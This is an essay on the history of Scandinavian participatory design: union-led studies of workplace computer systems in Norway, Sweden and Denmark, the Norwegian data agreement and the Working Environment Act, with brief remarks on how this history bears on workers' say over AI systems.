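# Scandinavian participatory design and workers' say over AI at work

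## Work, unions and computers in Scandinavia before 1970

Participatory design is the practice of designing a system together with the people who will work with it, based on the view that they have a right to influence it. It took shape in Norway, Sweden and Denmark in the 1970s, when trade unions and computer scientists began working together on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories and offices. The underlying question is who decides whether an employer brings in a system that changes people's work, what the system will do, and what happens to the people whose jobs it alters. Norwegian unions and employers had been arguing about this since at least 1907, at first over machines and over who counted as a skilled worker. By 1970 they had a body of rules that set the limits of what unions could do about computers and, much later, about AI.

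### Four degrees of say

The terms for how much say workers have are often confused. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy software to schedule its staff's shifts. Under a duty of information, the manager has to tell the workers' representative that the software starts in March. Under consultation, the manager also has to hear the representative's views before deciding, but can still buy the software. In negotiation, the two sides try to reach a binding agreement, for instance that the chain may use the software if it posts every shift two weeks ahead. If the talks fail, the employer can often go ahead anyway. Under co-determination, the chain can't use the software until the workers' representatives consent or an arbitration body rules on the matter.

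In practice, consultation gives a representative only the right to object, while under co-determination an objection also stops the software, at least until the arbitrators rule.

Scandinavian usage does not clearly separate co-determination from consultation. The Norwegian word *medbestemmelse* literally means co-determination, but nearly all the rules it refers to in Norway's main labour agreement amount to information and consultation. Byrkjeland (2000) has to use the word for these rules in *Utviklinga av arbeidarhovudavtalen 1935 til 1998*, a clause-by-clause history of the agreement, because the parties themselves did.

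### Nordic bargaining and the employer's right to manage

Norway is the best place to see how the system works, because the first union projects on computers began there. The two central organisations were LO, the union confederation, and NAF, the employers' confederation, which became part of a larger body, NHO, in 1989. (Denmark and Sweden each had their own LO.) Bargaining was highly centralised. Gustavsen and Hunnius (1981), in *Industrial Relations in Norway*, describe an LO of 35 national unions whose leadership could reject wage demands it thought excessive, and a NAF that sharply limited any single firm's freedom to bargain or to lock out its workers. They put the share of employees in unions at around 80 per cent, which looks too high. Figures in *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* show that 46.3 per cent of the labour force belonged to no union in 1977, while 38.1 per cent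 belonged to LO. The difference matters because rights that unions win in a collective agreement do little for people in workplaces without one.

The general provisions of the first nationwide collective agreement, the 1907 agreement for engineering workshops, gave employers an unrestricted right to manage. Employers could set the number of workers on each job, use whatever machines and methods they found suitable, and choose who would operate them. In 1911 the metalworkers' union demanded an added clause that would keep this right within the limits of the agreement, and the dispute nearly led to a major stoppage. LO got the provisions removed in 1920 by issuing an ultimatum, but NAF stated on the record that it would continue to exercise the same rights.

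A second fixed point is the peace obligation, the ban on strikes and lockouts while a collective agreement is in force. It goes back to the Labour Disputes Act of 1915, which distinguished two kinds of dispute. Disputes over what an existing agreement means go to a special Labour Court. In disputes over what a new agreement should contain, strikes and lockouts are allowed once the old agreement has expired. The employer decides when to buy new machines, and if they arrive halfway through an agreement, the workers cannot lawfully strike over them and can rely only on what the agreements already provide.

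The general rules came together in the Basic Agreement of 1935, which LO and NAF negotiated after years of costly conflict. In the 1931 lockout alone, employers shut out 80,000 to 90,000 workers for about six months. The Basic Agreement forms the first part of every collective agreement between members of the two confederations, and Norwegians often call it the constitution of working life. Lekve (2024), in *Einar Thorsrud, demokrati og den norske modellen*, a report that union branches paid for, presents it as a trade in which employers accepted limits on their right to manage in return for industrial peace. Byrkjeland is more critical, noting that the clause on influence was weaker than the one a government committee had drafted three years earlier, and that in treating the union's own representative as the person to negotiate with, the agreement mostly wrote down what many firms already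 did.

The organised workers in a firm elect shop stewards from among themselves, and the employer recognises the stewards as their spokesmen. Under the 1935 scale, the smallest firms had two stewards and firms with more than 750 employees had ten. Stewards had some protection against dismissal, but they also had a duty to keep relations at work calm and could not encourage an unlawful stoppage. The government committee had wanted stewards to be elected by secret written ballot. Byrkjeland thinks this might have been a step towards the continental pattern, in which a body separate from the unions speaks for employees inside the firm. LO and NAF dropped the idea, so in Norway workers continued to be represented in the workplace through their union.

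What the employer owed the stewards grew at each revision. Byrkjeland traces the steps:

| Basic Agreement of | What the employer had to do |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Confer with the stewards on work rules, on changes in working conditions that followed from major changes in operations, and on cuts in the workforce, unless special circumstances prevented it |
| 1947 | Confer without that exception, and also on permanent transfers to new areas of work |
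| 1954 | Tell the stewards how coming changes would affect employees |
| 1959 | Report on the firm's finances and production, let the stewards put their views before changes took effect, give reasons for overriding them, and sign minutes |
| 1966 | Discuss daily operations at least once a month, and plans for expansion, cuts or reorganisation as early as possible |

These provisions cover only information and consultation. LO argued in its commentary on the 1959 text that having to give reasons would constrain management whenever the stewards had argued their case well. Byrkjeland finds this a little naive, since employers could still do as they liked after giving their reasons. But the duty to inform and consult has legal force. In 1996 the Labour Court ruled against the drilling company Transocean, which had not told its stewards about crew changes because its customer, Statoil, had required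 secrecy in the contract talks. The court held that promising confidentiality to another company did not excuse the employer.

None of these clauses dealt specifically with computers. The nearest precedent was a set of guidelines on time-and-motion studies that LO and NAF agreed in 1947. An agreement on computers, the data agreement, followed only in 1975.

Denmark and Sweden had similar rules on stewards and workers' influence but set them out in different documents. The Danish union and employer confederations had recognised each other's organisations and the right to strike and lock out in a settlement of 1899, and they put the rules on stewards and influence into supplements to the wage agreements. Sweden's main agreement, signed at Saltsjöbaden in 1938, had no rules on stewards, and Sweden moved most of these matters into legislation in the 1970s.

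### The LO-NAF cooperation projects

After the war all three countries also set up joint committees to raise productivity. In Norway management appointed half the members of these production committees and the employees elected the other half. The committees could advise on efficiency, safety and training, but not on wages or working hours. By 1952 there were about 800 of them, but they were not very active, and later in the decade they were dying out. According to Byrkjeland, this was because nobody could discuss productivity seriously without discussing pay, and pay was a matter for the union. The LO congress had already concluded in 1953 that workers would need another basis for any real influence.

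At a conference in December 1960, a majority wanted to develop cooperation with management further, while a minority wanted formal representation, above all seats on company boards (Reime 1997, *Samarbeidsprosjektet LO/NAF og debatten om bedriftsdemokratiet*). In 1961, LO and the Labour Party set up a committee under Tor Aspengren, the leader of the metalworkers. The employers, who thought board seats would ruin industry, formed their own committee in February 1962. Both sides then turned to the same researcher, Einar Thorsrud, a psychologist who had been personnel manager at the chocolate maker Freia and now ran an institute in Trondheim. This led to the cooperation project, which the two sides ran jointly.

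According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation* (1994), NAF wanted the collaboration to bring rationalisation and better organisation, while LO wanted more power for workers. According to Lekve, the Federation of Norwegian Industries, on the employers' side, also hoped that joint research would keep Aspengren's committee from issuing ideological programmes.

The project began with board representation (phase A), as LO wished. Thorsrud and Fred Emery, of the Tavistock Institute in London, reviewed foreign experience and interviewed employee representatives on the boards of five companies. They found that the representatives had little contact with the people who had elected them and felt constantly pushed to judge matters from the company's side. Their 1964 report concluded that board seats would not normally be an effective route to industrial democracy, which had to begin with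 the individual's daily work. NAF used it against Aspengren's committee, which had come out in favour of employee influence over the choice of boards only months before the report.

Phase B, which began in 1964, tried the alternative in four factories. It was based on the socio-technical approach, which the Tavistock researchers had developed partly from a study of British coal mines. In those mines, teams that organised a whole cycle of work among themselves had done better in both safety and output than miners who were each given a narrow task under a newer method. *The Organization Theories of the Industrial Democracy Experiments Meet Contemporary Organizational Realities* (Klemsdal, Ravn and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach's two main ideas. Joint optimisation means looking for the best match between the technology and the social organisation of work, instead of simply fitting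 one to the other. Responsible autonomy means that a group takes responsibility for a complete cycle of operations and regulates itself. Thorsrud and Emery added a list of things people need from a job beyond pay and safety, including variety, the chance to learn, and decisions of their own to make.

Lekve describes the experiments, drawing on the researchers' own account. At the Christiania Spigerverk steelworks in Oslo, two self-governing groups of four to seven men ran wire-drawing for six weeks, and output rose by 20 per cent during the short period when all the conditions were in place. Management showed little interest in rewarding the gain with time off, and output sank back in the last weeks. The Hunsfos paper mill trained its operators to do several jobs each, turned foremen into instructors and received many technical suggestions. Three groups making electric heaters at NOBØ, near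 Trondheim, raised productivity by about a fifth, and the arrangement spread to other parts of the plant. At Norsk Hydro's fertiliser works, new recruits took a 200-hour theory course. Productivity was hard to measure there because one of the two plants was new, but management said the results met its expectations.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a few workplaces that researchers prepared with great care, including eight months of observation at Hunsfos. The steelworks is the most instructive of the four. The groups there had autonomy in how they worked but no claim on what their work yielded, and when the two sides disagreed about that, the experiment had no way to settle it.

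The project's critics on the left had said much the same. Aake Anker-Ording, a Labour Party man with allies in the metalworkers' union, attacked the phase A report for assuming that the shareholders are the company. The left-wing paper *Orientering* distinguished a micro problem, well-being and efficiency on the shop floor, from a macro problem, control at the top. It criticised Thorsrud for dealing only with the first, which owners naturally wanted to solve because it could raise their profits. Later writers on the labour process developed the criticism into theory. Friedman, whom Klemsdal and colleagues quote, used the very phrase "responsible autonomy" in 1977 for a management strategy of getting workers to identify with the firm's competitive aims so that they need little supervision.

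NAF was the first to fund phase A and offered to finance phase B alone, and the employers' proposals largely shaped the 1966 revision of the Basic Agreement. Reime still thinks it is wrong to see Thorsrud as the employers' man. Thorsrud wanted to reduce alienation, and he understood democracy in personal terms, as people feeling respected at work and leaving their mark on the product. Lekve admires Thorsrud but finds this view limited, because Thorsrud wanted to extend democracy to employees as individuals and had little to offer them as a union. The objection seems sound, since self-governing groups can improve a job a great deal without giving anyone the right to refuse a new system.

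However, employers who sponsored research did not always believe in harmony. According to *Before the Breakdown of the Saltsjöbaden Spirit of Labour Market Cooperation*, the employers' confederation was the main force behind Swedish research on work reform in the 1960s and endorsed the economist Eric Rhenman, who held that conflict between managers and unions inside the firm was unavoidable and healthy.

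In 1970 the Norwegian metalworkers' union decided on a study, for its own use, of computers. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Bergo (1975) call this the first major research project in Norway that a trade union had conducted without the employers.

### Three reasons to let users take part

By 1977 enough people were involving users in computer projects that two researchers, Bjørn-Andersen and Hedberg, listed the reasons for doing so. Bjerknes and Bratteteig report three. The first is that participation improves the knowledge designers use to build a system, since the people who do a job know things about it that manuals leave out. The second is that it gives people realistic expectations and so reduces resistance to change. The third is that it makes the workplace more democratic, because members of an organisation have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work.

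Bjerknes and Bratteteig call the first two reasons practical and the third cultural and political. An employer can act on the practical reasons just by consulting workers, and has an interest in doing so as long as their advice is useful. The third, democratic reason holds even where participation slows a project down or makes the system fit the task less well. It also requires more of the employer, since Bjerknes and Bratteteig take democracy to include the right to maintain a different opinion from those in power and to build up knowledge to support it. The democratic reason has a complication that the practical ones lack, because several groups usually have a stake in how work is arranged, and a system that strengthens one can take tasks away from another.

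### Two proposed uses in AI

Proposals to involve workers in AI now add two more specific purposes. One is value elicitation, which means finding out what the people affected by a system want it to respect or pursue. They might be asked, for example, whether a program that assigns home-care visits should put punctuality above time for conversation. The other is detecting harm once a system is running, on the reasoning that care workers will notice a bad schedule before anyone at head office does. Elicitation can stop at consultation, since the employer can ask people what they value and then ignore the answer. Detection depends more on protection, because workers who report harm need to be safe from dismissal, and under a peace obligation their colleagues cannot simply stop work until somebody acts.

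A division of labour that the negotiators of 1935 did not have to consider complicates both purposes. The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer, here usually an employer, uses it. Many workplace products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other firms build their applications, so the company that trained the model may not know which workplaces use it. If a Norwegian insurer uses such a product to sort claims, its stewards can ask the insurer for information, give their views before the system starts and demand reasons if management overrides them. The insurer can change which claims the system handles, when a person checks the result, and whether managers may use the data to judge staff, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Only the developer can do that, and it does not employ the claims handlers and owes their stewards nothing under the Basic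 Agreement. The stewards' objections reach the developer only if the insurer passes them on as a customer complaint.

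## 1970 to 1980: unions investigate computer systems

### The Norwegian metalworkers' project

In 1970, the congress of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, then the country's largest union, resolved to study computers from the workers' point of view. The union worked with the Norwegian Computing Centre, a research institute in Oslo, from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973. According to *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995), the union wanted an action plan that would strengthen its members' position whenever an employer brought in computers.

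The central researcher was Kristen Nygaard, who wrote up the project with Olav Terje Bergo. Nygaard already knew planning methods from the planners' side. According to the biographical entry *Kristen Nygaard*, he spent twelve years at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where he headed the groups for operations research, the mathematical analysis of decisions. He left after a conflict with the institute's director, who welcomed the power that such analyses gave the institute. He then became research director of the Computing Centre, where he worked on the programming language SIMULA.

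Pelle Ehn, a Swedish researcher who worked on the later project in Sweden, describes the first plan in *Scandinavian Design*. It looked like any other research project. A steering committee oversaw a project group of two researchers and two members of the national union's staff. The union's local clubs at four workplaces were to act as reference groups, commenting on the project group's work. The researchers would study two or three computer-based planning systems, survey the union's goals, turn those goals into demands on computer systems, and work out what the union needed to learn.

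The plan failed because the union's people in the factories and the national office could not apply the findings to their daily work. Ehn attributes this to the researchers copying a format that managers and consultants used with each other. Managers had clear goals and had discussed for decades how to use such results, while the unions had hardly discussed planning systems.

Ehn borrows a distinction from Åke Sandberg, a colleague on the Swedish project, that helps to explain why. A union negotiates wages and hours in short talks, with definite demands, usually in figures, that come from its members' own experience. Its aims for a production system are vague and hard to quantify. Members have to add technical knowledge to what they know from the job, and the design work may go on for years without an obvious moment to negotiate. Researchers who surveyed the union's goals for computer systems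 were therefore asking for opinions that most members had not yet had a chance to form. Anyone who tries to elicit workers' values about an AI system may have the same difficulty.

The project group then reversed the roles, so that the researchers supported the clubs. Each club picked problems that mattered at its own workplace and formed investigation groups of union members. Outside consultants helped the groups, and the company supplied consultants and other resources. The groups were to learn about planning, control and data processing, investigate the problems they had chosen, and press management for changes. They always began with something every worker recognised and sought technical knowledge when they needed it to get further.

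The groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours. Between meetings, members drafted proposals, discussed them with colleagues and attended courses. One group evaluated the company's planning systems, including an online production information system still under development. Others examined how participation had worked in practice in the planning of a new plant, proposed a reorganisation of a main assembly line, and drafted a programme on company policy for their club.

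The project also produced textbooks and training programmes on technology that other clubs could use without a researcher. Its most widely studied result was the series of agreements on computer systems that Norwegian unions and employers began to sign soon afterwards.

### What workers found at one factory

Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, report three findings from one of the four workplaces. First, the project showed that a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime because of how its makers had built it. Second, the system's shop-floor terminals accepted data but displayed none, so workers could report on a job but could not check its progress. Third, the factory was introducing computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, and no one could program them on the shop floor. Machinists who had decided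 for themselves how to cut a part would now run programs that someone else had written.

The terminals and machine tools worked as their designers intended, so testing them against their specifications would not have revealed these problems. The overtime finding was a forecast, which the workers made by comparing the system's design with what they knew about how the factory ran. The case is good evidence that workers can detect harm at the design stage, when changes are cheaper, but weaker evidence about harms that appear only after months of use.

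Managers and designers had not raised these points themselves, partly because they did not ask the people who would have noticed. According to *Users and computers* (Kyng, 1996), researchers on systems development at the time either ignored everyone below management until the new system needed operators, or treated workers as a resource for reaching goals that management had set. Designers who wanted to know how a workplace functioned usually asked the managers of the future users. The unions were little better placed, since they thought technical questions had one best solution and left them to management.

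Managers probably did not see these features as faults. Kyng writes that firms in this period widely used computers to control work, separating its planning from its execution. A terminal that only collects data is good enough for a planning office that wants figures from the shop floor. Programming the machine tools in an office also keeps decisions about method and pace with office staff.

The two explanations, ignorance and a difference of interests, call for different remedies. If designers simply overlooked the overtime, consulting the workers would have solved the problem, and a sensible employer would have been glad to hear about it. If managers wanted to take programming away from the machinists, they could have listened to every objection and still bought the same machines. The machine-tool finding looks more like a difference of interests, while the overtime finding could be either.

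### DEMOS and the Örebro repair shop

The Swedish project DEMOS, short for democratic planning and control in working life, ran from 1975 to 1979 with the support of the Swedish LO. Carlsson, Ehn and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Planning and control from the perspective of labour* that the project aimed to develop knowledge about planning, control and computer use based on the interests of workers and their unions. The team drew on computer science, sociology, economics and engineering and worked with unions at a daily newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro.

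Ehn gives the most detailed account of the Örebro case. In 1974 the State Railways told the State Employees' Union that they would introduce a computer-based planning system, ISA-KLAR, in their workshops. The union had got rid of piecework at the repair shop, and management hoped to use the new system to redesign the workplace and issue work orders automatically. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed repair workers about how they did their jobs, broke the answers into small steps, and combined them with a database of standard times for basic movements. ISA-KLAR could then generate instructions specifying which tools to fetch, when to crawl into position under the carriage and which pin to remove before which bolt.

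After two years, the union was dissatisfied with how little information and influence it had, and it turned to DEMOS. In March 1976 it formed an investigation group of 14 people. At first it asked the researchers only for data experts who could check whether the times in ISA-KLAR were right. In the discussions that followed, the union and the researchers came to agree that the timings mattered far less than the prospect that the system would take the skill out of repair work, and they took up the whole question of how to plan production.

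The group finished its basic investigation in June 1977 and first reported on what was good and bad in the shop. The move from piecework to fixed monthly wages had improved solidarity, job satisfaction and the quality of repairs. But planning was lacking, the pace of work on the engines was uneven, workers lost time hunting for tools and spare parts, and draughts and awkward working positions were harming their health. The union argued in management's project groups that the railway should solve these planning problems before anyone discussed computer-based time measurement. But management and its consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR under cover of technical discussion, and how the shops would plan their work in future never reached the agenda.

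The union's own group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the union and management had an agreement on its design and use. The national union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. Management then appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, to build and test a planning model for part of the work. The repair workers came from the union's investigation, which continued to support them, and in practice they did the design work themselves. They proposed that every worker should learn every task, from stripping an engine to final installation, and that the teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor adjustments.

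In May 1978 the union turned this experience into demands for a local agreement, which give the clearest picture of the negotiation model that DEMOS put forward. The union wanted to negotiate a project's directives before the project began and to approve the design methods. Any investigation would have to cover employment, the work environment and the organisation of work as well as technical and economic matters. The union would also carry out its own parallel investigation, and the employer would count the cost as part of the investment. Users and union representatives would take part in the design, with whatever training the union thought they needed. The union also demanded that rationalisation not reduce the need for skilled repairers or lead to work measurement of individuals or groups.

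Bjerknes and Bratteteig observe that the DEMOS model more or less institutionalises the conflict between employers and workers. The two sides have to agree on when they will negotiate, what each may find out beforehand and who pays for it, but not on what a good system is.

The long-term outcome at Örebro is encouraging but hard to interpret. Ehn relies on a later report from a democratisation project at the railway, which attributes this outcome to the union's perspective, its use of the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. But by then the repair shop had a new managing director whose ideas about efficiency largely overlapped with the union's, so it is impossible to tell how the agreement would have worked under a director who favoured ISA-KLAR.

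### The independent study group

The Örebro club had representatives in management's project groups for two years and gained little from it. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, explains that project members often cannot set up their own inquiries, or even call a meeting of colleagues during working hours. Others in the project treat what they say as the view of "the users", although those users have not given them their support. Management makes the final decision, and by then the participants have committed themselves to the system. *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) calls union representatives in this position "hostages". If the club objects later, management can reply that the club's own representative sat in the group.

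In response, unions and researchers developed the independent study group, which consists of union members, often with an outside consultant, and runs alongside management's project group. Under this approach, a union should join management's project only if it also sets up its own group. According to Kraft and Bansler, the study group is meant to give the union club its own expertise in technology and work organisation, reduce its risk of being overpowered inside management's project, and build a negotiating position that its members support.

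In Örebro, the repair workers in the planning groups of 1977 and 1978 sat with a supervisor and a production technician, much as earlier representatives had sat with management's people. But they had 14 colleagues behind them who had already studied the system and could tell them when a question looked technical but was about who plans the work. Kyng, looking back on work with Ehn, quotes their hypothesis that the most important prerequisite for a union taking part in management's design process is to build up knowledge in parallel and independently.

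A study group gives the union no new legal power. Under consultation the employer still decides, and the group only makes the union's objection better informed and harder to dismiss. The investigations also took a long time, 15 months in Örebro and another year for the follow-up. Kraft and Bansler concluded that the strategy had not greatly changed everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces, and they stress that a local union needs outside help to carry it through, so the demand that the employer pay for the union's investigation mattered as much as the right to hold one.

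In the mid-1980s Ehn and Kyng named this way of working the collective resource approach. In it, researchers and national unions help local unions build their own knowledge and bargaining strength, so that they can take the initiative on technology as well as respond to management's proposals. Kyng sums up the strategy of the 1970s as local action based on central support. The national union negotiates framework agreements, trains stewards and pays for research, and the local unions do the investigating.

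### DUE and the Danish courses

The Danish project DUE (democracy, development and computers) ran from 1977 to 1980. Its researchers set out to build resources inside the unions, as the Norwegian and Swedish researchers had, and to shape how universities taught systems development.

They criticised the standard phase model, in which a project passes through a fixed sequence of stages. Kyng argues that developing a system is a process of learning and inquiry, and that fixed phases sacrifice the learning so that outsiders can control the project. This affects workers when they discover what a system will do to their jobs only after the stage when someone could have changed the system.

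DUE also developed simple techniques for getting workers' knowledge into the discussion. "True stories" presented criticism of an existing system as a story that people without technical training could tell and understand. On workplace visits, workers who were about to get a system talked to people with similar jobs who already used one. Such visits give workers some evidence of a system's effects in operation, which examining plans cannot provide.

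The project reached the most people through a one-week union course for shop stewards and interested workers. Participants spent much of the week in groups, planning what their own clubs could do immediately. They also discussed longer-term action, the capabilities and limits of computers, user participation in systems development, technology agreements, and cases from various workplaces. Between 300 and 500 people took the course each year for 13 years, or roughly 4,000 to 6,500 places in total. That is a large number for a research project, though small compared with the 1.4 million members that Kraft and Bansler give for the Danish LO. Many participants were stewards, who could pass the training on to their whole clubs. Kyng credits the courses with a crucial role in helping numerous local unions influence management's projects.

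### Conflict, capital and skill

Unlike the cooperation projects of the 1960s, the three projects rejected what their researchers called the harmony view, on which conflicts in an organisation are misunderstandings that better analysis and communication will clear up. The researchers held that workers' interests are opposed to those of owners and the managers who act for them, and that analysis cannot remove this conflict. Bjerknes and Bratteteig report that, because the two sides have unequal power, the researchers thought they had a duty to support the weaker one. They added that researchers who do not reflect on their role often end up supporting those in power without choosing to.

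Ehn (1989), in *The Art and Science of Designing Computer Artifacts*, traces the approach's political background to the student revolt of 1968 and its demand that universities make scientific knowledge useful to ordinary people. Ehn's reason for working through unions is more practical. Workers already defend one another informally, through shared norms about how a good workmate behaves. The Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard called this the workers' collective in 1961. It can protect people, but it has no formal power and cannot plan changes of its own. Unions had formal power and could plan changes, and Ehn thought they were the only social force that could put industrial democracy into practice, despite their hierarchies and the distance between national offices and the shop floor.

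The theory of skill came largely from Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) Kyng lists among the main influences. Braverman argues that an employer who hires someone buys a capacity to work and still has to turn it into work, so managers have a lasting reason to control how people do their jobs. In his account, they deskill jobs by collecting skilled workers' knowledge in a planning office and dividing the work into pieces that less skilled, lower-paid workers can do. He uses computer-controlled machine tools as an example, arguing that machinists could program them but employers divide the work because it suits them. ISA-KLAR fits the theory almost exactly, since management's groups interviewed the repair workers about their craft so that a computer could use that knowledge to instruct them.

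The metalworkers' project ended the year before Braverman's book came out, so the book cannot have guided it. Kalleberg (1987), in *Some Scandinavian Contributions to the Field of Technology and Organization of Work*, also finds that the Swedish and Danish projects were more strongly influenced by Marxist conflict theory, and that union projects in Norway later became difficult to tell from socio-technical ones.

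On the main question, Kalleberg agrees with the socio-technical researchers that new technology often makes better jobs possible if the people who develop and introduce it want better jobs, and that critical sociologists underestimate how much choice there is. Örebro supports this claim, since the repair workers designed a workable shop without ISA-KLAR and a later director liked the idea. The DEMOS researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about who gets to make the choice. Ehn says that socio-technical criteria for good jobs are useful and that the problem was how employers applied them. The Swedish employers' confederation had promoted self-governing groups on the shop floor while leaving the hierarchy above them untouched.

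The opposition of capital and labour also leaves some things out. The employer at Örebro was the state, which had no shareholders to satisfy but still wanted detailed control of the work. Ehn acknowledges that workers also have conflicts among themselves, between skilled and unskilled, men and women, or members of different unions who all want to operate the new machine. An investigation group belonged to one union, and the theory offered little guidance on its obligations to the others.

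The available technology also limited the projects. Ehn reports that local unions could influence the introduction of a system, the training and the organisation of work only up to a point, partly because there were few good technical alternatives.

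## 1975 to 1986: a say over computers becomes a legal right

The union investigations of the 1970s needed documents, working time to study them, and an employer who would listen to the results before buying a system. At first, each local union had to get these from its own management. Between 1975 and 1986, agreements and laws in Norway, Sweden and Denmark made some of these general rights. Norway was first, less than two years after the metalworkers' project ended.

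### The Norwegian data agreement

According to LO's *Beretning 1975* (1976), the Norwegian confederation's annual report, LO and NAF agreed in late April 1975 on common rules for designing, introducing and using computer-based systems. This first data agreement was a framework agreement, which set rules for all members of both confederations and under which each firm and its union club could add a local agreement. It covered systems that directly affected employees and their working conditions, and systems that stored personal data.

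The parties widened the data agreement when they revised it together with the Basic Agreement in 1978 and again in 1982. From 1978 it covered any system a firm used to plan or carry out work, so a union no longer had to show that the system directly affected anyone. LO and NAF's *Basic Agreement of 1982* (1982), which includes the data agreement as a supplement, extended it to production machinery, administrative systems and any major technological change.

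The table compares the two later versions. The 1978 text comes from LO's *Hovedavtalen 1978–81* (1978), an edition with the confederation's commentary. LO's annual report for 1975 describes only the scope of the first agreement, so some rights in the 1978 column may date from 1975.

| Right | 1978 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Early information in plain language | Yes | Yes, and also about research projects |
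| A special representative with access to all documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Training for that representative | Yes | Yes |
| Joint instructions on storing and using personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the firm's own experts | No | Yes, to a reasonable degree |
| Outside experts at the firm's cost | No | Yes, if management consents |
| Advance discussion of how to organise the work | No | Yes |
| A defined purpose, with discussion before any other use | No | Yes |

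### Section 12 of the Working Environment Act

The data agreement applied only where the Basic Agreement did, which left out firms without a collective agreement. The Working Environment Act of 1977 covered those firms too. The ministry had circulated a draft of the act in December 1974, and the labour movement's educational association distributed about 25,000 copies of a booklet on it. LO estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 study groups discussed the draft. Their comments went to the national unions, and an LO committee used them to write a long letter to the ministry. In it, LO asked, among many other things, that employers be required to inform stewards about the control systems they used to manage the work.

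Section 12 covers how employers arrange work. In the English version in Deutsch's *International experiences with technological change*, employers must consider each employee's opportunity for self-determination when they plan work, and must try to avoid repetitive work and work paced by a machine or conveyor belt. The subsection on control and planning systems requires employers to keep employees and their elected representatives informed about the systems used to plan and carry out the work, and about planned changes to them. Employers must also train employees to understand the systems, and employees and representatives "shall take part in planning them".

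That wording goes further than the data agreement, in which the confederations only recommended that firms involve the employees directly affected. Section 12 also gave unions standards for judging the systems themselves. A steward could already complain under the data agreement that management had told the union too late, and could now also argue that a system made the work monotonous. But many of the standards require only "efforts", which are hard to enforce, and taking part in planning does not include a right to refuse the plan.

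If the two sides could not agree on how to apply section 12, they could negotiate under the Basic Agreement or turn to the state Labour Inspection. The data agreement refers to section 12, and LO said one purpose of the agreement was to secure the participation that the Act intended. The agreement added a person and a procedure for carrying out the Act's general duty.

### From first notice to final decision

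The employer first had to inform the stewards clearly, in language that people without specialist knowledge could understand. In its commentary, LO told stewards to expect an account of the firm's long-term plans for computing and an advance assessment of how a system would affect the organisation, including any cuts in staff. Firms should also avoid technical terms and foreign expressions.

The employer had to do this "as early as possible", with no minimum number of days. Some Canadian unions bargained for fixed periods instead. Deutsch cites a telephone agreement that required a year's notice and a postal agreement that required at least 120 days' notice, with a detailed description of the project and its foreseeable effects. A fixed period is easier to enforce because it leaves less room to dispute whether the employer gave notice in time. The Norwegian formula suits projects that take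 years to develop, where notice 120 days before the start would be too late to change anything.

The employees could then choose a special representative to look after their interests and cooperate with the firm. The 1978 agreement has no name for this representative, but LO's commentary uses the term *datatillitsmann*, or data steward. The data steward was additional to the firm's normal quota of stewards, and a large firm that made heavy use of computers could agree to have several. LO recommended choosing an existing steward, or at least giving the data steward a seat on the stewards' committee. This reduced the risk that the data steward would become a technical specialist with no part in the union's bargaining.

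Under the Basic Agreement, the union had to give the employer the names of newly elected stewards in writing, and LO warned that anyone the union failed to name would not have a steward's protection against dismissal. Under that protection, if LO claimed that an employer had dismissed a steward without just cause and sued in time, the dismissal could not take effect until the Labour Court had ruled, unless the reason was a shortage of work. The Basic Agreement counts data stewards among the shop stewards, so they presumably had the same protection.

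The data steward had access to all documentation on the programs and equipment that the agreement covered. LO explained this as a right to see every description of a system's content and structure. Other stewards and employees working on a project could see the documents they needed for it. The employer also had to provide training. The agreement mentions courses in systems work and project administration, thorough enough for the representatives to take an active part in design. In LO's view, before a course began, the two sides had to agree on who would pay for it.

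From 1982, Norwegian stewards could consult outside technical experts if necessary, and the firm would pay unless the parties had agreed otherwise beforehand. However, the stewards needed management's consent and had to go through their confederation. This gave the unions only part of what the Örebro repair workers had demanded, since an employer who expected an unwelcome report could refuse consent.

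The point at which employers had to hear the stewards also changed. LO and NAF's *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978) gave stewards the right to state their views before management's decisions on working conditions were "put into effect". A firm could therefore sign a contract with a computer supplier before hearing the stewards, as long as it heard them before starting the system. LO's commentary on the agreement was stricter, calling for information before the firm had made any essential decision. In 1982 the parties changed the general rule so that the stewards had to have their say before the firm "makes its decisions". The data agreement kept the old wording, but it states that it does not limit the relevant section of the Basic Agreement, so stewards could rely on the 1982 rule.

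When management overrode the stewards, it still had the older duty to give reasons and sign minutes. If a computer system later caused the predicted harm, a union could use the minutes to show what management knew when it decided.

If the parties disagreed about what the agreement meant, they negotiated locally, then through their organisations. If that failed, the dispute went to the Labour Court, where only LO and NAF could bring a case about the Basic Agreement. If the parties agreed on the meaning but could not settle the content of a local agreement, either side could refer the matter to the confederations. Nobody could impose a local agreement on an unwilling employer.

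The Basic Agreement was firmer about dismissals. If a firm wanted to depart from seniority when choosing whom to dismiss during cutbacks, the stewards had three days to demand negotiations between the organisations, and the disputed dismissals had to wait until the talks had taken place. A firm that had failed in its duty to inform had to guarantee dismissed workers at least two months' wages, counted from the day the stewards heard about the dismissals. The data agreement contained no comparable delay or payment for cases where a firm went ahead with a computer system against the stewards' advice.

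These rules also work better before a system starts than afterwards. The 1982 text recommends analysing a system's consequences, and the confederations promised to develop simple methods for doing so. The agreement covers the use of systems as well as their introduction, and the Basic Agreement provides for monthly talks on important changes in working methods. But employers had no duty to check after six months, for example, whether the analysis was right. A union that wanted such a review had to seek it in a local agreement.

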